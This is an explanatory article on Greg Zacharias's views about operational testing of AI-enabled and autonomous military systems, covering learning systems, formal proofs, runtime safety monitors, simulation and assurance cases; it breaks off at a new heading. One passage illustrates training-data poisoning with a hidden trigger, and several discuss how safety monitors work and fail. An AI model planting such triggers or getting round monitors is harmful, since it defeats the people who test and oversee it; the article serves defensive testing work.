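# Greg Zacharias on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems at the Pentagon's operational test office

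## Zacharias's job at DOT&E and the public record of his views

Greg Zacharias is an American engineer who has spent most of his career on how people and machines work together. From 2018 to 2021 he was chief scientist of the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests of whether new weapons work in the hands of the troops who will use them. By the end of his time there, the office was starting to see test plans for equipment with some autonomy. An autonomous system can choose its own actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Many such systems are also AI-enabled, meaning they run wholly or partly on artificial intelligence. Zacharias thought the usual test methods were poorly suited to these systems, and part of his job was to say what should change, but there is little public record of what he proposed.

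### How operational testing differs from earlier tests

A weapon traditionally goes through three rounds of testing. First, the manufacturer checks that it works. Then, in developmental testing, engineers measure whether it meets its technical requirements, such as speed, range or accuracy. Finally, in operational testing, the kind of soldiers, sailors or aircrew who will use the weapon take it through a mission in realistic conditions, and testers assess whether they could do the job with it.

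Suppose the Army orders a small scouting drone. The contract requires 40 minutes of flight, a radio link that reaches 10 kilometres and a camera that can distinguish a truck from a car at two kilometres. The drone meets all three requirements on a calm morning with the company's own pilots at the controls. Then an infantry platoon with two weeks of training takes it out at night, in the rain, while another unit jams the radio. The soldiers need 15 minutes to launch it, and the bright control screen ruins their night vision. Each time the jammer comes on, the drone loses its link and flies home. The platoon doesn't find the enemy, even though the drone still meets its specification.

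The developmental testers were right to pass that drone. Its problems come partly from the screen, partly from the training and partly from a contract that never mentioned jamming, and only a test with real crews on a real task brings all of these together. Raymond O'Toole, then DOT&E's acting director, wrote in early 2025, in the *Director's Introduction* to the office's annual report, that realistic test conditions routinely expose new vulnerabilities and ways of failing. DOT&E has an interest in saying so, but the drone shows why the claim is plausible. O'Toole also wanted the earlier rounds to become more realistic, so that testers find these problems while they are still cheap to fix. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, went further and recommended loosening the traditional order of three rounds, with continuous testing that extends into training and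 operations.

### What DOT&E does

Congress created the office in 1983. At the time, each service ran the operational tests of weapons it had requested, and the careers of the officers in charge of a program depended on its success. Members of Congress suspected that the services were testing their own weapons too leniently and making the results sound better than they were. They therefore gave oversight to a civilian director, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, who reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The services' operational test agencies still plan and run the tests, but DOT&E reviews and approves the plans for programs on its oversight list. The office was already small for this job before the Pentagon cut its staff in 2025.

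*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Zacharias, 2021), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, covers the office's duties roughly in the order they arise in a program. DOT&E's work starts before there is anything to test, with advice on requirements. It wants requirements that testers can check and that matter to the mission. A 10-kilometre radio link for the drone is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the platoon will find anything. A better requirement might be that a platoon with standard training should find nine out of ten vehicles in a given area within an hour, at night and under jamming.

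The program office then submits a test and evaluation master plan, which DOT&E must approve. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the plan covers the schedule, the resources for testing, the measures that help improve the system's reliability, and how the developmental and operational tests fit together. A program that has not set aside enough drones, crews and flying hours at this stage will struggle to find them later.

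The operational test agencies then write detailed plans for individual operational and live fire tests, and DOT&E approves them. In a live fire test, testers shoot at the system to learn how well it and its crew survive a hit, or fire its weapons at realistic targets to learn how much damage it can do. Zacharias also listed collaboration with developmental testers, which gives DOT&E an early look at how a system is performing.

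After the tests, the office writes its own evaluation and sends it to Congress and the Pentagon's leaders to inform the decision to produce or field the system. By law, a major program cannot move from its first small production runs to full production until the director has reported, but the director has no veto, and the Pentagon can buy a weapon despite a damning report. O'Toole signed the report on the F-35 fighter's operational tests in early 2024, after several years of testing, and shared the results with Pentagon leaders and the defense committees before the full-production decision on what he called a $2 trillion program. The testers had needed a special simulator because they could not stage dense enough enemy defences in open air.

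### The chief scientist

As DOT&E's chief scientist, Zacharias gave scientific and technical guidance on the office's overall approach to assessing major weapon systems, according to his biography for the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Workshop* (2021). The office assesses a system's effectiveness (whether users can do the mission with it), suitability (whether they can keep it running and live with it day to day) and survivability (whether it holds up when an enemy attacks it). The chief scientist's post is advisory. The director, who for most of Zacharias's time there was Robert Behler, has the power to approve plans and report to Congress, so an approval or a report from those years is not evidence of Zacharias's own views.

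The one office document Zacharias can claim is a science and technology strategic plan, which the same biography says he had recently completed for DOT&E. DOT&E says Behler released a science and technology plan in January 2021, very probably the same one. Later directors built on it. Nickolas Guertin, the next Senate-confirmed director, turned the effort into a strategy with five "pillars" in June 2022, and his successor, Douglas Schmidt, signed the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Zacharias had left by then. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) already lists Jeremy Werner as DOT&E's chief scientist.

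Zacharias came to testing from the study of human operators. He told a House subcommittee in 2015 that he had worked on people and machines for over 40 years, first on the space shuttle's autopilot, later on flight simulation and then on software that helps people make decisions. He co-founded Charles River Analytics, which did this kind of work for government and commercial customers. Air Force Times' *Air Force hires new chief scientist* (2015) also lists a seat on the National Research Council's human factors committee and research ties to two MIT laboratories on humans and machines. According to Haux (2015), in *AF assigns new chief scientist*, the Air Force announced his appointment as its chief scientist on 21 May 2015. Defense News' *Interview Air Force Chief Scientist Dr. Greg Zacharias* (2016) gives June as his starting month. A professional society's biography, AIAA's *Greg Zacharias*,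 places him at the Air Force from 2015 to 2018 and at DOT&E from 2018 to 2021, and lists Pasteur Labs as his later employer. More exact dates are less certain. WordDisk's *Greg Zacharias*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, puts his arrival at DOT&E in July 2018 and his move to Pasteur Labs, an AI-simulation company, in 2022. He was still in office on 28 July 2021, and Aptima's *Industry Leaders to Explore Innovations in Training* (2021), a notice for a panel on 1 December of that year, calls him the former chief scientist.

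Zacharias's background shows in his slide listing DOT&E's duties, where he paired "user-centered design", a standard phrase among human-factors engineers, with "user-centered test and evaluation". Someone with his training would treat a crew's trouble with a drone's control screen as part of what is being tested.

### The record of his views

Most of what outsiders can learn about his views on testing comes from those slides of 28 July 2021, which he presented under his DOT&E title while he held the job. No other known document from those years is as detailed. The deck has twenty slides, including five backups. Three slides list problems in testing autonomous systems, and two give recommendations. According to another, DOT&E had begun receiving test plans with "partial autonomy" in some component by that summer and was working on interim guidelines for them.

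Many points on the slides are fragments of a few words, so a reader without the talk has to supply the reasoning. Not all the ideas are his own. One slide lists seventeen earlier studies, papers and briefings, dated from 2004 to 2019, but he did not mark which of his points came from which. The slides are good evidence that he endorsed these points, but much weaker evidence that he thought of them first. The National Academies held the workshop for a committee that was advising an Air Force laboratory on research into human-machine teams, and the agenda lists him in the opening session with an Air Force engineering psychologist and a roboticist. He might have dwelt less on teamwork in a talk to weapons buyers, although the theme runs through his earlier work as well.

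Air University Press published *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) in March 2019, when Zacharias had been at DOT&E for some months, but the book comes from his previous post. *Autonomous Horizons* is presented as a product of the Air Force chief scientist's office and carries a disclaimer that the opinions are solely the author's. The title page names only Zacharias, but the report's documentation form also lists Steven Rogers and Mike Mendenhall of the Air Force Research Laboratory and Bert Peterson of the Air Force Institute of Technology. In the acknowledgments, Zacharias thanks nearly thirty other people for discussions and written sections.

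Testing is also a small part of the book, which runs to more than 400 pages. Its six groups of recommendations cover how autonomous systems should behave, their architecture, the problems researchers should work on, the development process, the organisation of the work and a shared "knowledge platform". Testing has a four-page appendix. The executive summary mentions it only as the last stage of the traditional development process, which the book recommends replacing with rapid prototyping and requirements that change as developers learn. The book is more useful for showing what kind of machine Zacharias had in mind. It recommends systems that learn from experience and leave room for emergent behaviour, which arises when several agents interact and which nobody programmed into any of them. Two years later, as a tester, he listed learning and emergent behaviour among the things that make autonomous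 systems hard to evaluate.

A keynote on 19 August 2019 shows that he had taken up the subject at DOT&E well before the slides. The one-sentence abstract for the half-hour lecture, *Force Modernization Opportunities and Issues* (2019), describes a brief overview of the office and of how it was preparing to test emerging technologies, with autonomous systems as the main example. The abstract is good evidence of what he was working on, but it doesn't include his conclusions. He may well have given other talks and interviews in these years.

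Zacharias did not yet have any responsibility for operational testing when he testified on 19 November 2015, and he mentioned the subject only briefly. In the hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016), he suggested that reusing software modules across systems might make testing more efficient, and he mentioned work with allies on verification. Asked in writing about test facilities and methods, he listed working groups and studies, including a 20-month Georgia Tech project on how test infrastructure would have to change for autonomous systems. The Navy's witness, Frank Kelley, said at the same hearing that it is very hard to try every scenario such a system could meet.

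On trust, Zacharias said that day that he wanted systems to perform well within their limits, and either the machine or its operator to recognize when it was exceeding them. He thought an adequate system that could explain itself might be better than an optimal one. He said people should train with these machines as they would with any team, and should develop the concept of operations, the plan for using a system in a mission, alongside the technology. He added that nobody should encourage trust "where it isn't deserved". He did not present these views as a theory of testing, but the 2021 slides' advice to testers includes training people and machines together and developing operating concepts alongside the technology. On those two points, at least, the slides reflect a view he had held for years.

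Zacharias hoped that a third volume of *Autonomous Horizons* would give a fuller account. The first volume, on human-autonomy teaming, came out in 2015 from the office of Mica Endsley, his predecessor as Air Force chief scientist and later the chair of the 2021 workshop. The second was the 2019 book. Near the start of his talk, Zacharias showed a slide headed "Towards a Three-Volume Set", which listed the key development issues planned for the third: cyber security, command and control, ways of countering an enemy's autonomous systems, and test and evaluation. The slide gives no publication date. It is unclear whether anyone finished the volume, which would have been the natural place for the reasoning that the slides leave out.

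## Why he thought learning and autonomous systems hard to test

### Why spare copies do not make software safe

Appendix I of the 2019 book contains the fullest argument about testing published under Zacharias's name, though a colleague may have drafted it. It begins with how engineers show that hardware is safe. They list the hazards, work out which combinations of faults could cause them, and design the system to keep the risk below an agreed limit. Most of the evidence comes from tests, but when the limit is very low, tests alone would take too long, so engineers also argue from the design, often by pointing to its redundancy.

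Suppose a scouting drone carries two altitude sensors and needs only one. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 missions, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same mission about once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). To establish that rate, testers only have to show that each sensor meets the 1-in-1,000 figure. Now suppose the drone runs two copies of the same navigation program, with a bug that an unusual combination of inputs triggers once in 1,000 missions. Both copies receive the same inputs and make the same mistake, so the pair still fails once in 1,000 missions.

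Two teams could write two different programs instead. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that this makes a system more dependable, but they call it unrealistic to assume that the two programs fail independently. Different programmers may well make mistakes on the same hard cases. Without independence, testers can't simply multiply the two programs' failure probabilities, and according to the appendix the evidence must then come from testing, which is "intractable".

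For that last step, the appendix cites *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car no safer than the human benchmark would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. So Rⁿ = 0.05, and n = ln(0.05)/ln(R). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion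 miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

"Intractable" is too strong as a general description. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury, about two months' driving for the same fleet, would match the human rate of reported injuries. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance needed for the same comparison on deaths in six weeks. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and it reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had. But it built that record largely by putting cars into service, which doesn't help an official who must decide before a system is fielded. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars also drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Few weapon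 programs have fleets that large, and an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody has prepared for.

How much testing is enough also depends on what the testers want to show. If the Army needs to know that the drone completes at least nine missions in ten, 29 missions without a failure give 95% confidence. Rare disasters are harder to rule out. Testers have usually tried to establish what a system can do, but with autonomy, as with other safety-critical technology, they mostly have to confirm what it won't do, according to *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon.

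### The problems on the 2021 slides

The redundancy argument applies to all software. In the July 2021 slides, Zacharias listed problems that come from autonomy itself. The drone examples below are illustrations and are not his.

He expected flexible machines in complex surroundings to produce "huge state-spaces". A state is one complete combination of outside conditions and the machine's internal condition. Ten factors such as wind, light and battery charge, with five settings each, give almost ten million combinations, and testing one a minute would take more than 18 years. Instead of trying every combination, testers have always chosen a spread of conditions and assumed that the system behaves much the same in between. If the drone can follow a truck in light wind and in strong wind, it can presumably do so in moderate wind. Zacharias called the state spaces "non-convex", apparently meaning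 that this inference can fail. The drone might switch to a different search routine in moderate wind and lose the truck. Tate made the same objection, and added that testers don't know all the factors that matter.

Flexibility also makes it harder to define what counts as passing a test. A contract can specify a radio's required range, but it can hardly list everything a drone should do when it is looking for tanks and finds a wrecked ambulance. Testers can't score a trial if they can't say which response was right. Zacharias wanted requirements that describe behaviour and that testers can trace from the manufacturer's tests to the operational ones. He thought the acquisition system wasn't ready for this because it centres on equipment and applies rigid processes to systems that keep evolving.

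Emergent behaviour is another difficulty. If twenty drones each move toward any vehicle they detect while staying 50 metres apart, a single decoy truck could draw the whole group away from the road it is supposed to watch, even though every drone obeys its rules. Tests of one drone would never reveal this. Zacharias thought that learning and emergent behaviour would make it hard for an evaluator or a human teammate to keep track of what the machines were doing, and even harder to design a rigorous test.

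Testers also need a concept of operations before they can write a realistic scenario. Traditionally, planners start from the existing concept, look for gaps, write requirements, develop the technology and then test it. Zacharias expected capable machines to disrupt this order, because soldiers would find new ways to use them. A platoon might learn that it works best to send two drones ahead and keep its scouts back. A test that pairs one drone with one scout would then measure a method the platoon has already abandoned.

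An enemy makes sampling less reliable because he can seek out conditions that the testers missed. Zacharias mentioned cyberattacks tuned to have subtle effects on perception or decisions, false data slipped into the training set ("poisoning") and attacks on AI in the field. Someone with access to the drone's training images might find the trucks that have a small yellow mark and label them as cars. The drone would pass its tests and then ignore enemy trucks with yellow marks. A National Academies committee that studied the Air Force's testing of AI warned in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the best current test technology may not detect some of these hidden triggers until they go off. The committee was less worried about attacks that need free access to the model, which much of the published research assumes, because ordinary protections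 on Air Force systems would probably prevent them.

Finally, Zacharias thought testers lacked the means to test these systems. He said there were too few test ranges and experienced people, certification methods were mostly manual and subjective, and the machines had little or no internal instrumentation. When the drone misses a truck, testers need to know whether the camera failed to pick it up, the software classified it as a car, or the planner ignored it. He also discussed safety monitors, which would themselves need testing.

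Instrumentation matters even when a test goes well. Tate cited a self-steering system from the chip company NVIDIA. When researchers checked which parts of the camera image influenced its steering, they found that it almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that show where the road is not. Someone who knows this might worry about how the system would handle a road with snow-covered edges, even after a perfect test in summer. Tate argued that testers can extrapolate to situations they never tried only if they know why the machine behaves as it does.

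### What happens to test results when a system learns

Zacharias expected autonomous systems to learn from training, from experience and from the rest of their fleet, and he thought current methods dealt poorly with systems that change. A simple calculation, not his, illustrates the problem. If a drone fails on a fraction p of its missions, its chance of completing n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This is the Kalra and Paddock formula, rearranged.

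After 300 missions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. But suppose the drone learned something after mission 200 that changed how it behaves. If only the last 100 missions count, the limit rises to about 3%, even though the drone has never failed. If every change resets the count, a drone that learns after every mission never builds up a record. Learning across a fleet also brings back the redundancy problem, because drones that share what they learn can all fail in the same way.

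Discarding the results of 200 missions because of a small change would be wasteful, but to keep them, testers need some reason to think that the new version is no worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much the strength of that reason matters. If the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 uses and testers are 90% confident that the new one is at least as good, the new version's worst-case expected failure rate before testing is about 10%. This is because the remaining 10% of doubt could mean a version that fails every time. A few tests would rule out anything that bad. Still, they found that even testers who are certain of an improvement will be too optimistic if they start from the old version's reliability and add the new results.

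In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much old evidence counts in an easier case, where a self-driving car stays the same and only the season changes. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They left software updates for future work. Updates are probably harder, at least when they involve retraining, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour almost anywhere, whereas a programmer who repairs one isolated module can often say what else the repair could affect.

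The testing chapter of the Air Force study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), draws on Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI program. The committee expected the amount of retesting to depend on how much an update changes, and expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests. For systems that can kill, or on which a mission or people's safety depends, it agreed with DOT&E that every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding, possibly in simulation. It gave no formula for the length of such a test, and a DOT&E official told the committee that the office had no "tried-and-true" test designs for AI. DOT&E set out its own rules on retesting in the 2024 manual.

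Developers can avoid much of the trouble by freezing the model before the test and fielding the same version. All 300 missions then count, at least for conditions like those in the test, and the objection about changing systems mostly stops applying until someone retrains the model. Someone probably will retrain it. The National Academies committee thought fielded models were certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. Freezing the model also prevents it from learning from experience, which the 2019 book recommended.

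It is also less effective for AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, because many agents keep a memory from one task to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. Over time the agent mixes its own earlier inferences with real observations. Its behaviour can drift while the model and the software stay the same, so no new version number prompts a retest. If developers freeze the memory too, the agent can no longer do its job. The problem is no longer remote, because in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a program called Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and offer commanders options.

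### How much of this was common ground

Most of the problems Zacharias listed were familiar by 2021. Tate had presented ten recurring challenges in October 2019, and five of them closely match entries on Zacharias's slides: changes after fielding, emergent behaviour, exploitable vulnerabilities, operating concepts that form part of the design, and the need to instrument "machine thinking". A sixth, the quality of training data, overlaps with Zacharias's worry about poisoning. The other four have no clear counterpart on the slides: working out whether the autonomy caused a mission's success or failure, checking the machine's internal model of the world against reality, measuring how far people trust the machine, and keeping test ranges safe without relying on an operator's common sense.

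The National Academies committee agreed in 2023 that systems which keep learning need continued testing, that fielded AI needs instrumentation, and that attacks on models need separate tests. It said that deciding which requirements to test against was a fundamental and persistent challenge. It also found that the Air Force had no service-wide cadre of AI experts and mostly improvised its AI testing. The committee's list of the main differences between AI and other systems omits emergent behaviour among several machines, perhaps because the Air Force's AI work had so far concentrated on image recognition and language processing.

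This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these people read and briefed one another. The earlier studies Zacharias listed include a 2018 IDA paper that Tate co-wrote, and the committee heard from DOT&E. They also did not agree on everything. Tate asserted that machines that work with people in real time need a more sophisticated safety argument than fully autonomous ones. If he was right, the "partial autonomy" that had begun to appear in DOT&E's test plans was not necessarily an easy place to start.

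Several of the problems remained after Zacharias left office. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that defence organisations used to predictable software may be unprepared for AI that is variable, brittle and opaque. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices and concluded that testers still struggle to define the range of an agent's possible behaviour, to keep evidence current and to predict how a group of agents will behave from tests of each one. They describe three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different troop positions and timetables, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied mainly on public documents and reasoning about how agents work. They acknowledge that classified programs may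 already have closed some of the gaps.

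## The test methods he recommended

The appendix to the 2019 book recommends a combination of methods rather than a single replacement for traditional testing. The methods are mathematical proof, reasoning from parts to the whole, safety monitors, simulation, more efficient live tests, and a written argument that ties the evidence together. In his 2021 slides, Zacharias kept simulation, new statistical methods and formal arguments, and added advice on design and management. The slides didn't list formal verification, and they mentioned monitors only as one more thing to test.

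Neither document reports a trial of these methods on a weapon program. The best public evidence of how they have fared is a pair of guidebooks from the Pentagon office for developmental testing, which is separate from DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. Both are advisory, so programs can ignore them. The worked examples below are illustrations and are not from Zacharias.

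### Proofs about software and its parts

Formal verification starts with a model of the system and a rule in mathematical language. Suppose the rule is that the scouting drone never goes below 30 metres unless a soldier has ordered it to land. In model checking, one form of the method, engineers reduce the drone to the states that matter: say four flight modes, a radio link that is up or down, ten battery levels and twenty altitude bands. That makes 1,600 combinations (4 × 2 × 10 × 20), and a program can follow every possible step from one to another. The result is either a proof that the rule always holds in the model or a sequence of steps that breaks it. The program might find that the drone keeps descending if the soldier cancels a landing just as the radio fails, a combination that testers could fly for months without trying.

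The proof covers only the model, so a gust of wind that the engineers left out of it can still push the drone too low. A rule such as "never below 30 metres" is easy to write down, but nobody can define exactly which camera images show a truck. For neural networks, the appendix therefore suggests more modest proofs, such as limits on the range of possible outputs. Large networks are also hard to verify. The Department of Defense's February guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, far fewer than a large language model has. Most formal methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. In AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a task force that included Zacharias concluded that investment in formal methods and digital engineering had not substantially reduced the cost of verification.

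Engineers can also divide a system into parts and give each part a contract stating what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. Suppose the drone's camera software guarantees that its estimate of the distance to any vehicle is correct to within 10 metres when visibility is above one kilometre. The navigation software guarantees that the estimated distance never falls below 60 metres. In that visibility, the two contracts together keep the drone at least 50 metres from any vehicle. If the manufacturer changes the camera, engineers only have to check that the new one meets the same contract. Zacharias's advice to build autonomous systems from modules within a common framework would make this method easier to use.

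In fog, the camera's assumption fails, so the 50-metre guarantee no longer holds, even though neither part has broken its contract. The AIAA task force called contract-based designs brittle in unexpected situations and recommended research into voting, in which a system combines the answers of several redundant components. Voting helps only if the components make different mistakes, so running two copies of the same navigation program wouldn't help.

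### Runtime assurance

For parts that engineers can't verify well enough in advance, the appendix suggests monitoring the system while it operates. A monitor can detect faults and help people diagnose them, or it can override the system. The appendix's example of an override is a ground collision avoidance system, which takes control of an aircraft when a crash is imminent and returns control to the pilot when it is safe.

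Suppose a pilot passes out 3,000 metres above the ground and the aircraft dives at 300 metres per second. Many times a second, the collision-avoidance system reads the aircraft's position and speed, compares its likely path with the terrain, and calculates how much height a recovery would take. If pulling out takes 900 metres and the designers want a margin of 150, the system leaves the controls alone until the aircraft reaches 1,050 metres, 6.5 seconds into the dive. It then overrides the controls, pulls the aircraft up, and gives control back once the path ahead is clear.

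A margin of 900 metres would look safer, but the system would then step in at 1,800 metres and interrupt pilots who dive low on purpose. Pilots might well switch it off. The AIAA task force wanted monitors that don't restrict a system too much.

In a learning system, a neural network might fly the aircraft while a monitor watches for dangerous choices and a simpler, more dependable controller stands by as a backup. Testers then have to show that the monitor catches those choices and that the backup works, rather than that the network never makes a dangerous choice. According to the Department of Defense's September guidebook, a validated monitor lowers the strength of evidence needed for certification. It also lets testers try riskier manoeuvres.

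Zacharias objected that monitors have to be tested too, and summed up the problem as "homunculi all the way up". A homunculus is a little man people imagine inside the head to explain how a person sees. He would need a smaller man inside his own head, and so on without end, just as a monitor might need its own monitor.

The usual reply is that a monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks. The collision-avoidance system needs only the aircraft's position and speed, a terrain map and some physics, regardless of how a pilot or a neural network chose the dive. Engineers may be able to verify all of that, in which case they don't need a second monitor to check the first. The AIAA task force took this view, saying that pairing a complex controller with a simple monitor may make certification feasible because the proof of safety would then depend on the monitor.

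This works for avoiding the ground because height is easy to measure and pulling up is nearly always safe, but it doesn't work when applying the limit requires judgement. A monitor that stops an armed drone from attacking ambulances has to recognise ambulances, and if engineers could verify software that does this reliably, they would have put it in the drone itself. The monitor in the Department of Defense's February guidebook has a similar problem, because it might have to determine whether the current input resembles the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. Those checks are much harder than measuring height and may themselves rely on machine learning.

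The switch to the backup can also be dangerous. The February guidebook advises testers to check that it works in time in both directions, and that a human backup isn't too tired or too slow. The Department of Defense's September guidebook describes a 2023 case in which a team studied the hazards of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and changed the flight-test procedures in 49 places. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transfer to a human safe might itself have been unsafe.

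Even a perfect safety monitor can't show that a system is useful. A scouting drone that flies home whenever its software's confidence is low would hurt nobody, but it would fail its operational test because it would find very little.

### Simulation and sequential tests

Zacharias wanted testers to make "massive use" of simulation and automated testing. Once testers have models of the drone, its sensors, the terrain, the weather and the enemy, they can simulate 100,000 flights and see how performance changes with conditions. The Department of Defense's September guidebook recommends alternating between many cheap tests and a few realistic ones. Suppose the simulated drone finds 95% of trucks when visibility is above 900 metres, but only 40% when it is below 700. Real flights in clear air or thick fog would add little, so testers would fly mostly when visibility is between 700 and 900 metres.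 If the results differ from the simulation's, testers correct the simulation and run it again.

Testers most need simulations for conditions in which they have no live data, but simulations are also least trustworthy there. The Department of Defense's February guidebook cautions that the usual ways of validating a simulation don't extend to such conditions, where the system may behave quite differently. Enemy tactics are one example, because adversaries try to hide them. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends common, validated simulation tools so that programs don't each build their own. That would save work, but an error in a shared model of the enemy would skew the results of every program that used it.

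Live tests are expensive, so the appendix also recommends testing in sequence and using each result to decide what to do next. A standard statistical rule shows how this can reduce the number of missions needed. Suppose the Army would accept a drone that completes 95% of its missions and reject one that completes 80%. Testers start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, after each success and by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, after each failure. The score is how many times more likely the results would be with the good drone than with the bad one. To keep the chance of each wrong decision at about 5%, testers accept the drone when the score reaches 19 and reject it at 1/19. They would accept it after eighteen straight successes or reject it after three straight failures. When results are mixed, it takes about eight successes to make up for one failure.

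The rule assumes that the missions are comparable and that the drone stays the same, so it wouldn't hold if the drone were retrained halfway through. The missions also stop being comparable when testers deliberately choose difficult conditions, as simulation encourages them to do, because the success rate in borderline visibility is not the rate a platoon would see over a month. Testers therefore also need missions that represent ordinary use. Zacharias asked for new statistical methods for systems that change or behave unpredictably, but he didn't describe any. The Department of Defense's September guidebook suggests Bayesian methods, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. How much they help depends on how far the earlier results still apply.

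### Assurance cases

In an assurance case, engineers start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. The appendix gives these cases a key role because they can combine proofs, simulations and live tests. On his slides, Zacharias recommended formal assurance arguments to supplement subjective judgements of risk.

Suppose the Army wants to show that its drone can safely operate near an infantry platoon in daylight. A short version of the case might look like this:

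| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone stays above 30 metres except when landing | A proof that the altitude monitor follows its rule, and 60 flights in which testers ordered a dive |
| It lands without touching anyone | 20,000 simulated landings, and 300 real ones among mannequins, all without contact |
| Soldiers can stop it in an emergency | Trials in which 24 soldiers with standard training all stopped it within three seconds |

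The engineers also have to explain why the evidence is good enough. As with the 300 clean missions earlier, 300 clean landings can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would be far too high here. Most of the support for the second claim therefore has to come from the simulation, and the engineers must give reasons in the case to trust it.

Suppose two platoons land their drones side by side during an exercise. The rotors throw up dust, each drone treats the other's dust cloud as an obstacle and moves sideways, and one of them hits a soldier, even though both worked as designed. The second claim no longer holds for landings near another drone, but the evidence for the other two is unaffected. The Army could allow only one landing at a time within 100 metres, add a claim that soldiers will follow this rule, and test whether they do.

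It could do all this before anyone fully understood the interaction. This is why assurance cases are valuable, according to the appendix. Surprises may have no identifiable root cause, it warns, so testers need an argument they can revise as new surprises appear.

The example also shows the main weakness, which is that a case can look complete when nobody has thought of a particular risk, here a second drone. The Department of Defense's September guidebook advises engineers to look for such challenges to the claims, called "defeaters", and to answer them in the case. It also warns that large cases are expensive and hard to manage, and that confidence in the whole argument is difficult to calculate. If the Army adds a restriction after every accident, the drone may become hard to use, even if it is well documented.

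### Designing systems that people can test

Zacharias wanted testers to influence a system's design, partly so that developers would build in "cognitive instrumentation", which he described as a combination of sensors, assessors and "explainers". Suppose the drone flies past a truck. Its log might show that the camera captured the truck, that the software rated it 60% likely to be a car and 35% likely to be a truck, and that the planner skipped it because the soldiers had asked for trucks. The testers would then know to examine the image classifier.

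The log still doesn't show why the classifier scored "car" highest. People can't interpret the inner workings of many modern models, according to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, and theory doesn't yet provide practical tools for predicting how well a model will perform. An "explainer" that offers a reason is another piece of software that could be wrong, so the homunculus problem returns. In September 2025, the Department of Defense called cognitive instrumentation an emerging solution and acknowledged that resources for it were lacking. Testers who don't know which parts of a system use AI are a long way from having detailed records of its decisions, and CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to disclose those parts so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI".

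He advised curating training data, protecting it from poisoning, and enriching it so that the system copes better with unfamiliar conditions. The Department of Defense's February guidebook gives similar advice in the form of specific checks on whether the labels are correct, whether the data cover the whole mission, and whether artificial images serve the purpose as well as real ones. This is probably one of his easier recommendations to adopt, because testers can examine a dataset before anyone has built the rest of the system. But they need access to it, and the September guidebook warns that companies may refuse to share data they consider proprietary.

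Zacharias also wanted a single "T&E lifecycle" to replace the separate cultures of contractor, developmental and operational testing. Common data formats and networks would help testers use one another's results. He said the change should preserve "legal firewalls", presumably the rules that keep operational testers independent. The two aims are in tension, because an evaluator who has spent three years helping to improve a drone may find it harder to fail it.

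The Pentagon now promotes a similar idea, "developmental Test and Evaluation as a Continuum", in which testing runs from early research until after fielding. Its September guidebook still lists the change to this approach as an overarching challenge, partly because testers have to work faster without losing credibility.

### Testing the human-machine team

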